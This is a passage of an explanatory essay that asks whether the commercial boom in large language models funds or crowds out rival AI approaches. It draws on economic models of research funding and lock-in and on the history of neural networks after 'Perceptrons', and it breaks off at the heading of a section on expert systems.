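# Does the commercial boom in large language models fund or crowd out other approaches to AI?

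## What counts as an alternative to LLMs, and what would crowding out mean?

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to be useful. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, put them at the center of commercial AI, and since then most of the field's money, computing power and talent has gone into making them larger and better. Other approaches to AI existed before the boom and still do, and researchers and investors disagree about whether the boom has funded them or taken resources from them. The question matters more to people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, to need something other than an LLM. Part of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "alternative"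 and "crowding out".

### How developers build an LLM

An LLM is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through many layers of simple computing units, and the strength of each connection between units is called a parameter. In training, a program compares the network's prediction for the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this "pre-training" takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

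Nearly all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. Its central operation is attention. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as softmax(q·kᵀ/√d)·v, where d is the length of the query and softmax converts the scores into proportions. Attention lets the network link a pronoun directly to a name several pages earlier, but a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

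Transformers also train efficiently. An LLM writes one token at a time, but during training the whole text is already available, so the network can learn to predict the token at every position at once, as *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) explains.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The rewards may come from human preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Developers have used automatic checks to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

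Scaling means improving a model mainly by using more computing power, more data and more parameters. It appeals to investors because the gains follow a regular curve. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained small LLMs at five compute budgets and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0618, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by about 13%. This is expensive, but predictable enough for a company to plan a large training run around it. Since January 2025, however, gains have come increasingly from training stages after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

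### Nearby alternatives

Alternatives differ in how much of this recipe they replace. Those closest to LLMs change the network design or how the model generates text, but keep large-scale training on text.

State-space models replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. At each step, the network updates the summary h from its previous version and the current input u, by the rule h(i) = A·h(i−1) + B·u(i), and computes its output from h. In Mamba, the best-known family, A and B depend on the current input, so the network can keep some information and let the rest fade. Computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the network has to compress everything into the summary and cannot look up an individual earlier token. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey, finds Mamba-based models comparable to transformers at modeling language, yet suggests that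 state-space layers may end up complementing transformers instead of replacing them.

Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with state-space or other recurrent layers, put that suggestion into practice. Jamba, an early example, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Recurrent layers are the nearby alternative that has spread furthest, and they have spread as parts of LLMs. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 published LLM designs and finds no hybrids among the six from 2022–2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. Those counts overstate the number of such hybrids because they include models that only combine different kinds of attention, and the sample is hand-picked. The survey's comparison of eleven high-performing open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download)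 as of September 2026 is better evidence. Five of them contain recurrent layers, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8, and all eleven keep some form of attention.

Diffusion language models generate text in a different order from ordinary LLMs. In the most common kind, the network starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at each pass, usually beginning with those it can predict most confidently. It learns to do this by restoring texts with a random portion deleted. The benefit is faster output. Wang and colleagues cite open diffusion models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary LLMs of comparable accuracy, and company reports of speeds up to ten times as fast. Inception Labs' *Introducing Mercury 2.5* advertises 1,107 tokens per second, at a quality the company compares to that of the large labs' cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

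A diffusion model takes more compute to train than an ordinary LLM that predicts text equally well. A widely quoted estimate was 16 times as much. After training about 1,700 models, Wang and colleagues estimated 12.8 times for the basic design under a fairer score, 7.8 times for a newer design that fills in blocks of 32 tokens, and 3.0 times for the newer design with blocks of four. Smaller blocks reduce diffusion's speed advantage, because the model can write at most one block per pass. All the models in the study, including the diffusion models, were transformers.

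### Distant alternatives

Distant alternatives change what the system learns from or how it represents knowledge.

A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company in this area, said it enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of lifting a cup before moving its arm. The obstacle is data. *From Tokens to States* (2026) points out that an LLM needs only raw text, of which the internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens, whereas a general world model needs records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Somebody has to collect those records with sensors or simulators. Some of the lead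 that LLMs have therefore comes from readily available data, and they would have that part of it even if investors had never favored them.

A system learns from experience by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Familiar examples are the programs that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that self-play, evolutionary search and exploration in simulation can produce systems that surpass human performance without imitating people. However, most human activities lack the unambiguous score that games provide.

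Symbolic approaches represent knowledge as explicit rules or programs. One such approach, program search, looks for a program that turns each example input into the matching output, then runs that program on a new input. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, recommended program search in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The puzzles come from ARC, a test Chollet designed so that memorized knowledge would help as little as possible. People who use program search on ARC typically start with 100 to 200 basic operations and combine them into long programs. Searching the combinations blindly is hopeless, so Chollet would have a neural network propose the most promising next step.

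Brain-inspired systems copy features of biological nervous systems that LLMs lack. Spiking networks, for instance, communicate in brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, and some researchers run them on specialized low-power chips. Other researchers look for learning rules in which each connection changes based on nearby activity, with no error signal from the network's output.

These groups overlap a good deal. The survey *World Models* (2026) includes world models built on recurrent networks, transformers and diffusion, and *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives IRIS as an example of the transformer kind. *From Tokens to States* treats the LLM as a special case of a world model, one whose states consist only of text. LLM developers already use reinforcement learning, which is a sort of learning from experience, and Chollet's program search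 relies on deep learning. Anyone counting "work on alternatives" has to decide how to classify such cases. By the definition above, a transformer that learns from video and robot actions is a distant alternative because its source of knowledge differs from a chatbot's, even though its architecture is the same. Someone who sorts by architecture would group it with the LLMs and count less work on alternatives.

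### Three senses of crowding out

People who say that LLMs crowd out other work may mean that there is less of that work than before, that it makes up a smaller share of AI research, or that there is less of it than there would have been without the boom. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers before the boom, 300 of whom work on alternatives to LLMs. A few years later it has 5,000, with 500 working on alternatives. The number working on alternatives has risen by two-thirds, but their share has fallen from 30% to 10%. An optimist could cite the number and a pessimist the share, but neither shows what the boom caused.

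Crowding out, in the proper sense, is the shortfall between the number of people who work on alternatives today and the number who would if the boom had never come. If the field would have grown slowly to 1,200 people and 30% of them still worked on alternatives, there would be 360, and the boom has added 140 to reach today's 500. If some other advance would have brought the field to 2,500 people with the same share, there would be 750, and the boom has reduced the number by 250. The break-even point is a field of about 1,670. The answer therefore depends on the size and makeup of AI research in a world without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. Evidence about totals and shares is useful only so far as it helps to estimate the shortfall.

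The share does matter for the separate question of which approach reaches AGI first. Alternatives could have more people working on them than ever and still fall further behind LLMs each year. Lock-in might begin this way, where a technology stays dominant because of its early lead even though a rival would have done better with equal investment.

Totals can also hide changes in the mix. If 100 of the original 300 researchers worked on nearby alternatives and 200 on distant ones, and the later 500 are split 400 and 100, then the number working on distant alternatives has halved while the total grew. A head count also gives a researcher with a few borrowed chips the same weight as one with a data center.

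### The two positions

Chollet made the best-known case for crowding out in the same June 2024 interview. He told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it caused the leading labs to stop publishing their research and set off a burst of hype in which LLMs "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He recalled that perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

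Chollet argues that variety drives progress, and that a much larger field in which almost everyone works on versions of one idea can discover less than a small and scattered one. This could be true even if the number of people working on alternatives hasn't fallen. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point more bluntly ("Homogeneity kills research"). They add that shared tools and benchmarks give the leading design momentum, which narrows the search and can leave the field at a solution that is only locally the best. Closed publishing makes this worse because outsiders can't build on what the labs learn, though secrecy is a separate harm that could exist without crowding out.

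The estimate of five to ten years is the weak part of Chollet's claim. He offered no calculation for it, and it depends on his belief that LLMs are an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI. If LLMs are instead a large part of how AGI will be built, the same concentration of effort may have brought it closer. He was also launching a prize that day, worth over a million dollars, for ideas that could beat ARC. Six months later OpenAI's o3 model scored about 87% on ARC puzzles, using a lot of computing power. That result counts against his view of what LLM-based systems can learn to do, but it doesn't show what the neglected ideas would have achieved.

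The contrary view is that the boom enlarges every budget in AI. Before it, ambitious research happened mainly in universities and a few corporate labs. Now investors fund research directly, and one investor quoted in a January article on Low's blog (2026) calls the venture-backed lab "a new thing". LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li have each raised roughly $1 billion for world models, according to Fortune (2026). Investors probably would not have put that much into a research program with no product in 2021. On this view, LLMs made AI credible as an investment, which helps even skeptics of LLMs raise money.

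The LLM boom can support other approaches through shared technology and people as well as money. The diffusion study by Wang and colleagues used an LLM company's hardware (about 136,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips), a standard LLM design and a public LLM dataset to make a rival to LLMs cheaper to train. Its first author, from Cornell, did the work during an internship at Amazon. Researchers also move from LLMs to other approaches. ABC News reports that Louis Castricato spent more than seven years on LLMs, decided that the fundamental research was over, and left a degree at Brown University to found a world-model company. These are single cases, and diffusion models are similar enough to LLMs to reuse nearly everything built for them, while a spiking network or a program-search system can reuse much less.

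The two positions are partly compatible, since budgets for alternatives may have grown while the range of ideas being seriously tried has shrunk. They disagree about what would have happened without the LLM boom. Those who believe in spillover think the extra money and people would mostly have stayed out of AI, while Chollet thinks they, or at least the most able people, would have gone into other approaches to AI.

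### What LLM-based systems can do in December 2026

How much the world loses by neglecting alternatives depends partly on how far LLMs get without them, and they have already got far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to the end of 2025, reported that AI had achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not carry out multi-day projects independently or solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. AI has since overcome the mathematical limit by settling several famous open problems. The limit on long projects is weakening, since agents built on LLMs often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same report cites an estimate that the complexity of the software benchmark tasks such agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

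## Why would a boom in one technology starve its rivals, or feed them?

Nobody can observe how AI research would have developed without ChatGPT, but economists have models of how a surge of money into one line of research affects others. They developed these models with defense contracts, medical grants, cars and typewriters in mind, so some fit AI better than others. Each model isolates a single cause, and different causes affect budgets, hiring and publications differently.

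### Scarce researchers

Most research spending goes to salaries, and scientists take years to train. When a big new buyer arrives, employers compete for much the same group of people, so part of the new money raises pay instead of funding more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found this pattern in US government research spending, which raised wages significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is close to defense. Conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high.

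Companies that get no federal money suffer too, because they have to match the higher pay. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column that discusses Goolsbee's findings, gives the example of computer manufacturers, which employ electrical engineers. Mining and civil engineers got no such raise, since their work had little to do with defense. By the same logic, LLM companies should most hurt the alternatives that need the same kind of staff. A diffusion-model start-up competes with OpenAI for engineers who can manage large training runs, while a lab that builds spiking networks may recruit mainly neuroscientists.

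Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 700 of them working on LLMs and 300 on alternatives. LLM employers then expand from 700 to 1,100 posts and raise pay until they fill them all. If 300 newcomers join the field, it has 1,300 people, and alternatives shrink to 200. If 600 join, alternatives grow to 500. The break-even point is 400 newcomers, one for each new LLM post. This assumes the field would not have grown without the boom. If it would have grown by 10% with the same mix, alternatives would have had 330 people, and the break-even point rises to 430 newcomers.

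Spending on alternatives can stay level even as researchers leave them. If the number of researchers working on alternatives falls from 300 to 200 and each one costs 50% more than before, total spending is unchanged.

Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, found that more valuable patents attracted few additional inventors to a research field. They matched US patents from 1970 to 2019 with stock-market estimates of their value. When the average value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. At that rate, doubling the value would attract about 10% more inventors. The response also weakened over time, from 0.17% before 1996 to 0.07% afterward.

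These figures stop before the LLM boom, and it's hard to say whether they suggest that a boom draws researchers away from rival approaches, because that depends on how the field is defined. If the field is AI as a whole, few outsiders come in, so LLM companies have to hire people away from alternatives. If it is LLMs alone, few people enter even from elsewhere in AI, so researchers on alternatives mostly stay where they are.

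The scarcity of researchers should also ease with time. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe a "dynamic attraction effect", in which higher pay now draws more people into research later. That depends on having enough places to train them, which is why Romer (2001) warned in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that paying companies to hire more scientists achieves little if universities don't produce more. The LLM boom is four years old, barely long enough for a student it inspired to finish a doctorate, so losses from scarcity should have been worst in the first few years.

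### The cost of changing fields

The example above treats researchers as interchangeable, as if anyone working on alternatives could take an LLM job tomorrow. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how hard it is to get medical researchers to change topics, using data on which scientists applied for grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had set aside for specific topics. Getting them to work on even marginally different topics took a substantial amount of money. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference". The published abstract leaves out this estimate, so it is only a rough guide.

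Money mattered much less than how closely the topic resembled the scientist's existing work. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

If AI researchers are anything like this, switching costs protect alternatives at the start of a boom. A specialist in symbolic program search would have to learn a new field to earn an LLM salary, and many would rather not. Students have no specialty to give up, so a field far from LLMs could keep nearly all its professors and still lose most of its recruits. The damage would take a decade or so to become obvious. The same costs would then slow the recovery, because people who had spent that decade on LLMs would be hard to retrain. Alternatives closer to LLMs are at less risk,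 since an engineer who can train a transformer already knows most of what it takes to train a state-space model.

AI researchers probably move more easily than medical scientists. They share programming tools, many don't need a specialized laboratory, and LLM companies can offer much larger raises than a grant can. Funders of neglected approaches can take some encouragement from Myers, who also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

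### Early leads that become permanent

Scarcity and switching costs cannot explain why a better technology would lose for good. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, proposed that this can happen because many technologies improve as more people use them. Arthur (1983) had already presented the model, with its full workings, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

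Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers prefer A. They get 10 points from A and 7 from B, plus one point for every earlier buyer of whichever they choose. The other half get 7 from A and 10 from B, plus the same bonus. These numbers are illustrative; Arthur used letters. At first everyone follows their own taste. But suppose the first four buyers all prefer A. The fifth prefers B, which offers 10 points, but A now offers 7 + 4 = 11. The fifth buyer therefore takes A, which raises A's lead to five, and every later buyer takes A too.

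With these numbers, a lead of four buyers decides which technology wins, and it takes 16 buyers on average for one technology to reach that lead. The two technologies are equally likely to win. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which the buyers would arrive, could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each buyer of B adds two points to its value instead of one. The same opening run of four still tips the market to A. After 20 buyers, A is worth 30 points to the next person who likes A and 27 to the next who likes B. If the same 20 people had bought B, B would be worth 47 points to the first person and 50 to the second. Yet each buyer chose the best option available at the time.

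A small subsidy can't undo this once it has gone on for a while. After four purchases of A, a bonus of just over one point would win back the next B-lover, but after 20 purchases it would take more than 17 points. Arthur's 1989 article adds that lock-in can get worse when people base their choices on what they expect others to choose later.

This might apply to transformers. Every team that trains one adds to the stock of software, known fixes and experienced engineers that the next team can use. Chip makers also design for the most popular workload, and an AI method that suits existing chips may win for that reason alone. AI researchers call this the hardware lottery.

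However, Arthur showed that lock-in depends on a technology continuing to benefit from its popularity. If the gains from experience run out, two technologies can share a market. Popularity can even make a technology less attractive by raising the price of what it needs, as with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken. LLM developers have this problem with chips and skilled staff, but it only helps alternatives that need different chips or staff, because the others pay the higher prices too.

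Unlike AI investors, Arthur's buyers choose once, can't wait, and get nothing if a technology improves later. A venture capitalist who backs a world-model company can accept years of poor results because the fund will share in any later success. Arthur suggested that a government could pay for exploration of the less popular path, and private investors now fund some of this exploration. His buyers also have to pick A or B, whereas LLM developers can take the useful part of a rival design, as they did when they put recurrent layers into hybrid models. Lock-in therefore looks more plausible for large-scale training on text than for any particular arrangement of layers.

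### Research that pays off too late

*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that patient investors could fix the problem. In its model, a scientist divides time between a technology in use today and another that might replace it later. Success on today's technology pays at once. Success on the possible replacement pays only if the switch happens and nobody has improved on the scientist's work by then. Patents help little, because an inventor who goes far enough beyond an earlier patent owes no royalties on it.

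Let p be the chance of a switch and v the chance that somebody else improves on the work before the second period. Success on today's technology is worth 1 + (1−p)(1−v) to the scientist, and success on the replacement is worth p(1−v), omitting a factor common to both. If p is 50% and v is 90%, these values are 1.05 and 0.05, a ratio of 21 to 1.

Society also benefits from the improvements that other people build on top. If each improvement raises quality by 20%, the replacement is worth 0.59 to society and the alternative 1.59, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The effect on how the scientist's time is divided depends on how quickly extra effort becomes less productive. If the chance of success rises with the square root of time spent, the scientist gives the replacement about 0.2% of the available time, while society would want it to get about 12%.

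The gap between the two widens as progress speeds up. When v approaches 100%, the scientist abandons the replacement altogether, because someone will surpass any early contribution before it can earn anything. AI moves unusually fast, so v is presumably high.

Acemoglu then builds a larger model with many scientists and continuous time, and finds an equilibrium in which nobody works on replacements, even though they benefit from spillovers. Whenever the leading technology improves, a replacement that has fallen too far behind improves along with it, so the gap never exceeds a fixed number of steps. A rival technology can thus get better during a boom while research on it disappears. Better state-space models or cheaper robot training alone therefore don't prove that there is no crowding out.

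Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrated the argument with electric cars. They had no mass market yet, so an innovation in them would not earn much right away.

In Acemoglu's larger model, the market invests too little in alternatives only if a switch to one of them is likely enough. If LLMs will lead all the way to AGI, concentrating on them may be right, so the argument can't persuade someone who already believes that. Acemoglu also warns that cases where more variety would have helped don't show that it was a good choice given what people knew at the time.

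Alternatives survive in this model because scientists differ. Some are more optimistic about a switch, have skills that suit the neglected technology, or enjoy working on it. LeCun and Chollet would both qualify. Acemoglu finds that such people reduce the inefficiency but don't remove it. Stock ownership may reduce it further, since an early backer of an AI start-up can sell shares at a profit long before the technology has customers.

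### Crowding into hot problems

Researchers can also divide themselves poorly among problems even when every problem pays off immediately. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who each choose a problem, with the reward going to whoever solves it first. The simplest example has two researchers and two problems, a hot one worth 3 and another worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two researchers on the same problem have a combined chance of 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

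The second researcher to join the hot problem raises the chance of a solution by only 1/8, but has an even chance of being the one who wins. Joining is therefore worth 3/4, compared with 3/8 for the other problem, so both researchers choose the hot one. Half of the second researcher's expected gain is taken from the first researcher's expected winnings.

In a single round, society loses nothing if the two researchers don't split up, because the expected total is 1.5 either way. Over two rounds, the expected total is slightly higher if they split up at the start (2.55 against 2.50). If the hot problem goes unsolved in the first round, they can still work on it in the second, but neither researcher has much reason to take that into account.

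The losses can be larger with many problems and many researchers. If researchers never change problems, the best allocation produces up to about 20% more value than the market does. If they keep moving between problems, and the spread of the problems' values is based on patent data, the market achieves only 28% of the possible value, or 17% if moving costs almost nothing, according to what Hopenhayn and Squintani call back-of-the-envelope calculations. The number of researchers is fixed throughout, so new entrants can't fill the neglected areas.

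A technology can attract many firms because it is easy to improve, as well as because it is valuable. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue that firms race toward easy but less valuable discoveries, and also take on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the benefits. Patents and prizes may not correct these distortions, because they reward discoveries without accounting for the alternatives that firms passed over. An LLM company that can gain a few points on a benchmark by training longer has a similar incentive to choose the easy work. Competition may also lower quality. Hill and Stein's model in *Race to the Bottom* predicts that scientists rush the most promising projects and do them worst, for fear that a competitor will publish first.

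Concentrating researchers on one problem isn't always wasteful. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that in Bryan and Lemus's setting, where researchers face no switching costs and don't duplicate work, everyone should work on the most valuable problem and then move together to the next. An LLM enthusiast could defend the present boom on those grounds, but the obvious objection is that researchers do face switching costs, as Myers describes.

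These models also treat each problem as separately valuable. LLMs and their alternatives are partly different routes to the same goal, so if one route reaches AGI, the others may lose much of their value, but if it fails, they become worth far more. The case for variety then rests on insurance against LLMs falling short. The value of that insurance depends on how likely they are to do so, and the racing model leaves it out. Racing could also happen among the alternatives. Once world models become fashionable, investors may rush to fund them and leave program search as short of funding as before.

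### How a boom can feed its rivals

There is good evidence that money for one purpose can increase research spending elsewhere. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, examined 26 industries across OECD countries over 23 years, along with a long-running survey of French firms. Because governments might favor industries that are already growing, Moretti and his colleagues used changes in defense budgets caused by wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government. A 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research by 5 to 6%. Figures on wages and employment suggested that companies hired more research staff and didn't just pay existing staff more.

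Moretti and colleagues agree with Goolsbee that crowding out can happen when specialized staff are scarce. They list three conditions that can instead lead to more private research: the new money pays for expensive facilities that private projects can share, knowledge spreads to other firms, or firms have good projects but can't borrow to fund them. All three could hold in AI. But the study measured whole industries and individual firms rather than separate technologies, so the extra private research may have gone into the same technologies that the government was funding.

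Myers (2024) reports in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that about half of the patents resulting from NIH funding concern diseases other than the one the money was for, and that gains in one area did not come with matching declines in another. But knowledge about one disease may transfer to another more easily than knowledge about LLMs transfers to, say, spiking networks.

The LLM boom can help other approaches most directly by making shared inputs cheaper. Software and published methods can be copied freely, so when Wang and colleagues used a standard LLM design and a public LLM dataset in their diffusion study, they left no less for anyone else. But chips and engineers in use at one company aren't available to another. The boom makes these scarcer at first and more plentiful later, once factories and universities have expanded. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that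 innovations are worth about twice as much to society as to the innovator, so the benefit others get for free can be large. How much of that benefit a given alternative gets depends on how much of the LLM toolkit it can use.

Founders and investors made rich by LLMs can fund research that could not otherwise borrow enough money. An engineer with several million dollars in LLM shares can spend two years on an unfashionable idea, and one who helped build a famous model will find it easier to raise money for a new project. Investors who did well out of LLMs have more money to risk and some confidence in AI research. However, their tastes affect what gets funded, and people who made their fortunes by scaling may want to scale something else. The money may also run out if LLM companies lose value.

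Incumbents may fund alternatives as a hedge. A company whose whole business is LLMs has the most to lose if something else replaces them, and a small research team costs it little. On the other hand, a company gains less from a new product that takes sales from its old one, which economists call the replacement effect. Incumbents can also hire researchers to hold back competitors. In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, established firms recruit researchers partly to make them more expensive for would-be rivals. Their data are consistent with this, since fewer new firms appear and productivity grows more slowly where incumbents spend more on research, especially where researchers are hard to find. The number of people on an LLM company's "alternatives" team therefore doesn't show whether the company hired them as a hedge or to hold back rivals.

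Finally, the leading technology's weaknesses create demand for alternatives. The success of LLMs meant that many customers wanted to process long documents, and attention takes a lot of compute on long documents, so state-space layers gained a market. In Acemoglu's terms, part of the replacement technology becomes profitable now, which removes the main reason for neglecting it. This helps alternatives that fix something LLM customers already complain about, but not an approach that would need ten years of work before it could compete with a chatbot at anything.

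### Which assumptions matter most

Most of the disagreement is about how quickly the supply of researchers and chips grows. If it grows more slowly than LLM companies' demand, other approaches lose out, and money alone won't help them because it mainly raises prices. If it grows faster, the boom can leave them with more people than they would otherwise have had. Crowding out could therefore dominate in some years and spillover in others.

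The effect also depends on how similar an alternative is to LLMs. Similar approaches can use LLM tools, hire LLM engineers and sell to LLM customers. Less similar ones benefit less from each of these, although they may also face less competition for staff. They depend more on patient investors and on researchers willing to act on a minority view.

Lock-in depends partly on whether LLMs keep improving as more people work on them. If progress slows, investors have a reason to fund other approaches and Acemoglu's switch becomes more likely, though switching costs would delay it. If progress continues, it will be harder for alternatives to catch up, but also less clear that neglecting them was a mistake.

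The table applies each mechanism to the alternatives. The models mostly concern money and people, so the entries for papers and hardware are extrapolations.

| Mechanism | Money | People | Papers | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Budgets hold up but buy less | Fewer, until training catches up | Fewer where staff overlap with LLMs | Dearer while chips are short |
| Switching costs | Large sums move few people | Students leave first | Slow decline, slow recovery | Little direct effect |
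| Increasing returns | Falls as the LLM lead grows | Drift to LLMs | Rivals fade or become parts of LLMs | Chips suit transformers better each year |
| Late payoffs | Scarce until LLMs falter | Mainly dissenters | Few, from a handful of groups | Little made for designs without customers |
| Racing | Chases whichever alternative is hot | Bunch together, move often | Many near-duplicates | Demand follows the hot designs |
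| Cheaper shared inputs | Goes further | More, mostly nearby | More, mostly nearby | Cheaper for designs that run on LLM chips |
| Rich founders and investors | Rises and falls with LLM fortunes | Leave LLM companies to start new ones | May lag if start-ups keep secrets | Start-ups can afford large clusters |
| Hedging by incumbents | Small internal budgets | Stay inside LLM companies | Depends on company secrecy | Access to the company's own chips |
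| Demand from LLM weaknesses | Goes to fixes for known problems | Move toward those fixes | Cluster around LLM shortcomings | New chips where customers will pay |

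## What did earlier technology booms do to their rivals?

Economic models isolate one cause at a time, but in a real boom several act at once. Four past cases, three from the history of AI and one from nuclear power, show how these causes combined. In each, one technology attracted most of the money for years, and the alternatives had to find support elsewhere.

### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

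In the 1960s two approaches to AI competed for support. Researchers in symbolic AI gave computers explicit rules, while others built neural networks that learned from examples. The most famous neural network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who both favored symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such machines.

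A perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections can't even learn "exclusive or", which is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose it adds up a weight for each input that is on, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It must output no when both inputs are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so each weight has to exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on. A network with more layers can compute this function, but in 1969 researchers had no good way to train one.

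The book is usually said to have ended funding for neural networks for more than a decade. A 1988 study by the US defense research agency DARPA gave roughly this account. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the damage came before the book. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks in 1966, when funding for its Minos machine ran out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning methods worked well. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get money for the large machine he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, a former ONR official, said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt's difficulties began well before the book.

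Denicoff recalled that ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA chose symbolic AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a single ARPA project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, at least 15 times what Denicoff said ONR could offer. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell remembered him receiving more, hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, though that figure may include Rosenblatt's other projects, such as experiments on memory in rats. The colleague blamed the loss of this money on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that restricted the military to research with a direct military use. On either account, Rosenblatt lost the money much more because of what military funders wanted than because of a proof about perceptrons.

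The growth of symbolic AI hurt neural networks. It gave the SRI group an alternative to neural networks, and they went on to do leading work in robotics. The symbolic AI laboratories that ARPA funded also controlled access to most of the computers. But Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grants at ONR, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s. Researchers also had no method for training several layers, so ARPA's millions probably wouldn't have produced anything like today's neural networks.

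*Perceptrons* had more influence on what happened afterward. Its proofs covered only single-layer machines, and the authors' pessimism about deeper networks rested on intuition, but many people took the book as a verdict on the whole field. Olazaran argues that hardly anyone was left in a position to reply, and adds in a later article that this reading of the book resulted from symbolic AI becoming the established and legitimate approach. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert himself compared the standard history to a fairytale.

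Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Geoffrey Hinton in Britain, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and others worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, although Minsky claimed in 1981 that ten years had gone by without another significant paper on perceptrons. Much of this research belonged to neuroscience or psychology, where ARPA's preferences mattered less, and Europe was relatively strong in it. Research on neural networks, which eventually succeeded symbolic AI, therefore survived largely on money meant for studying brains.

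In 1979 Hinton and James Anderson brought some of these scattered researchers together at a small meeting in California. A group based at the University of California, San Diego, then developed and promoted back-propagation, which trains networks with several layers by working backward from the error in the output to calculate how each connection should change. By one estimate that Olazaran cites, the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, so a dollar bought about 10,000 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1966. Digital computers, which had earlier helped symbolic AI defeat Rosenblatt's partly analog machines, now made it cheap to simulate neural networks.

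### The expert-systems boom

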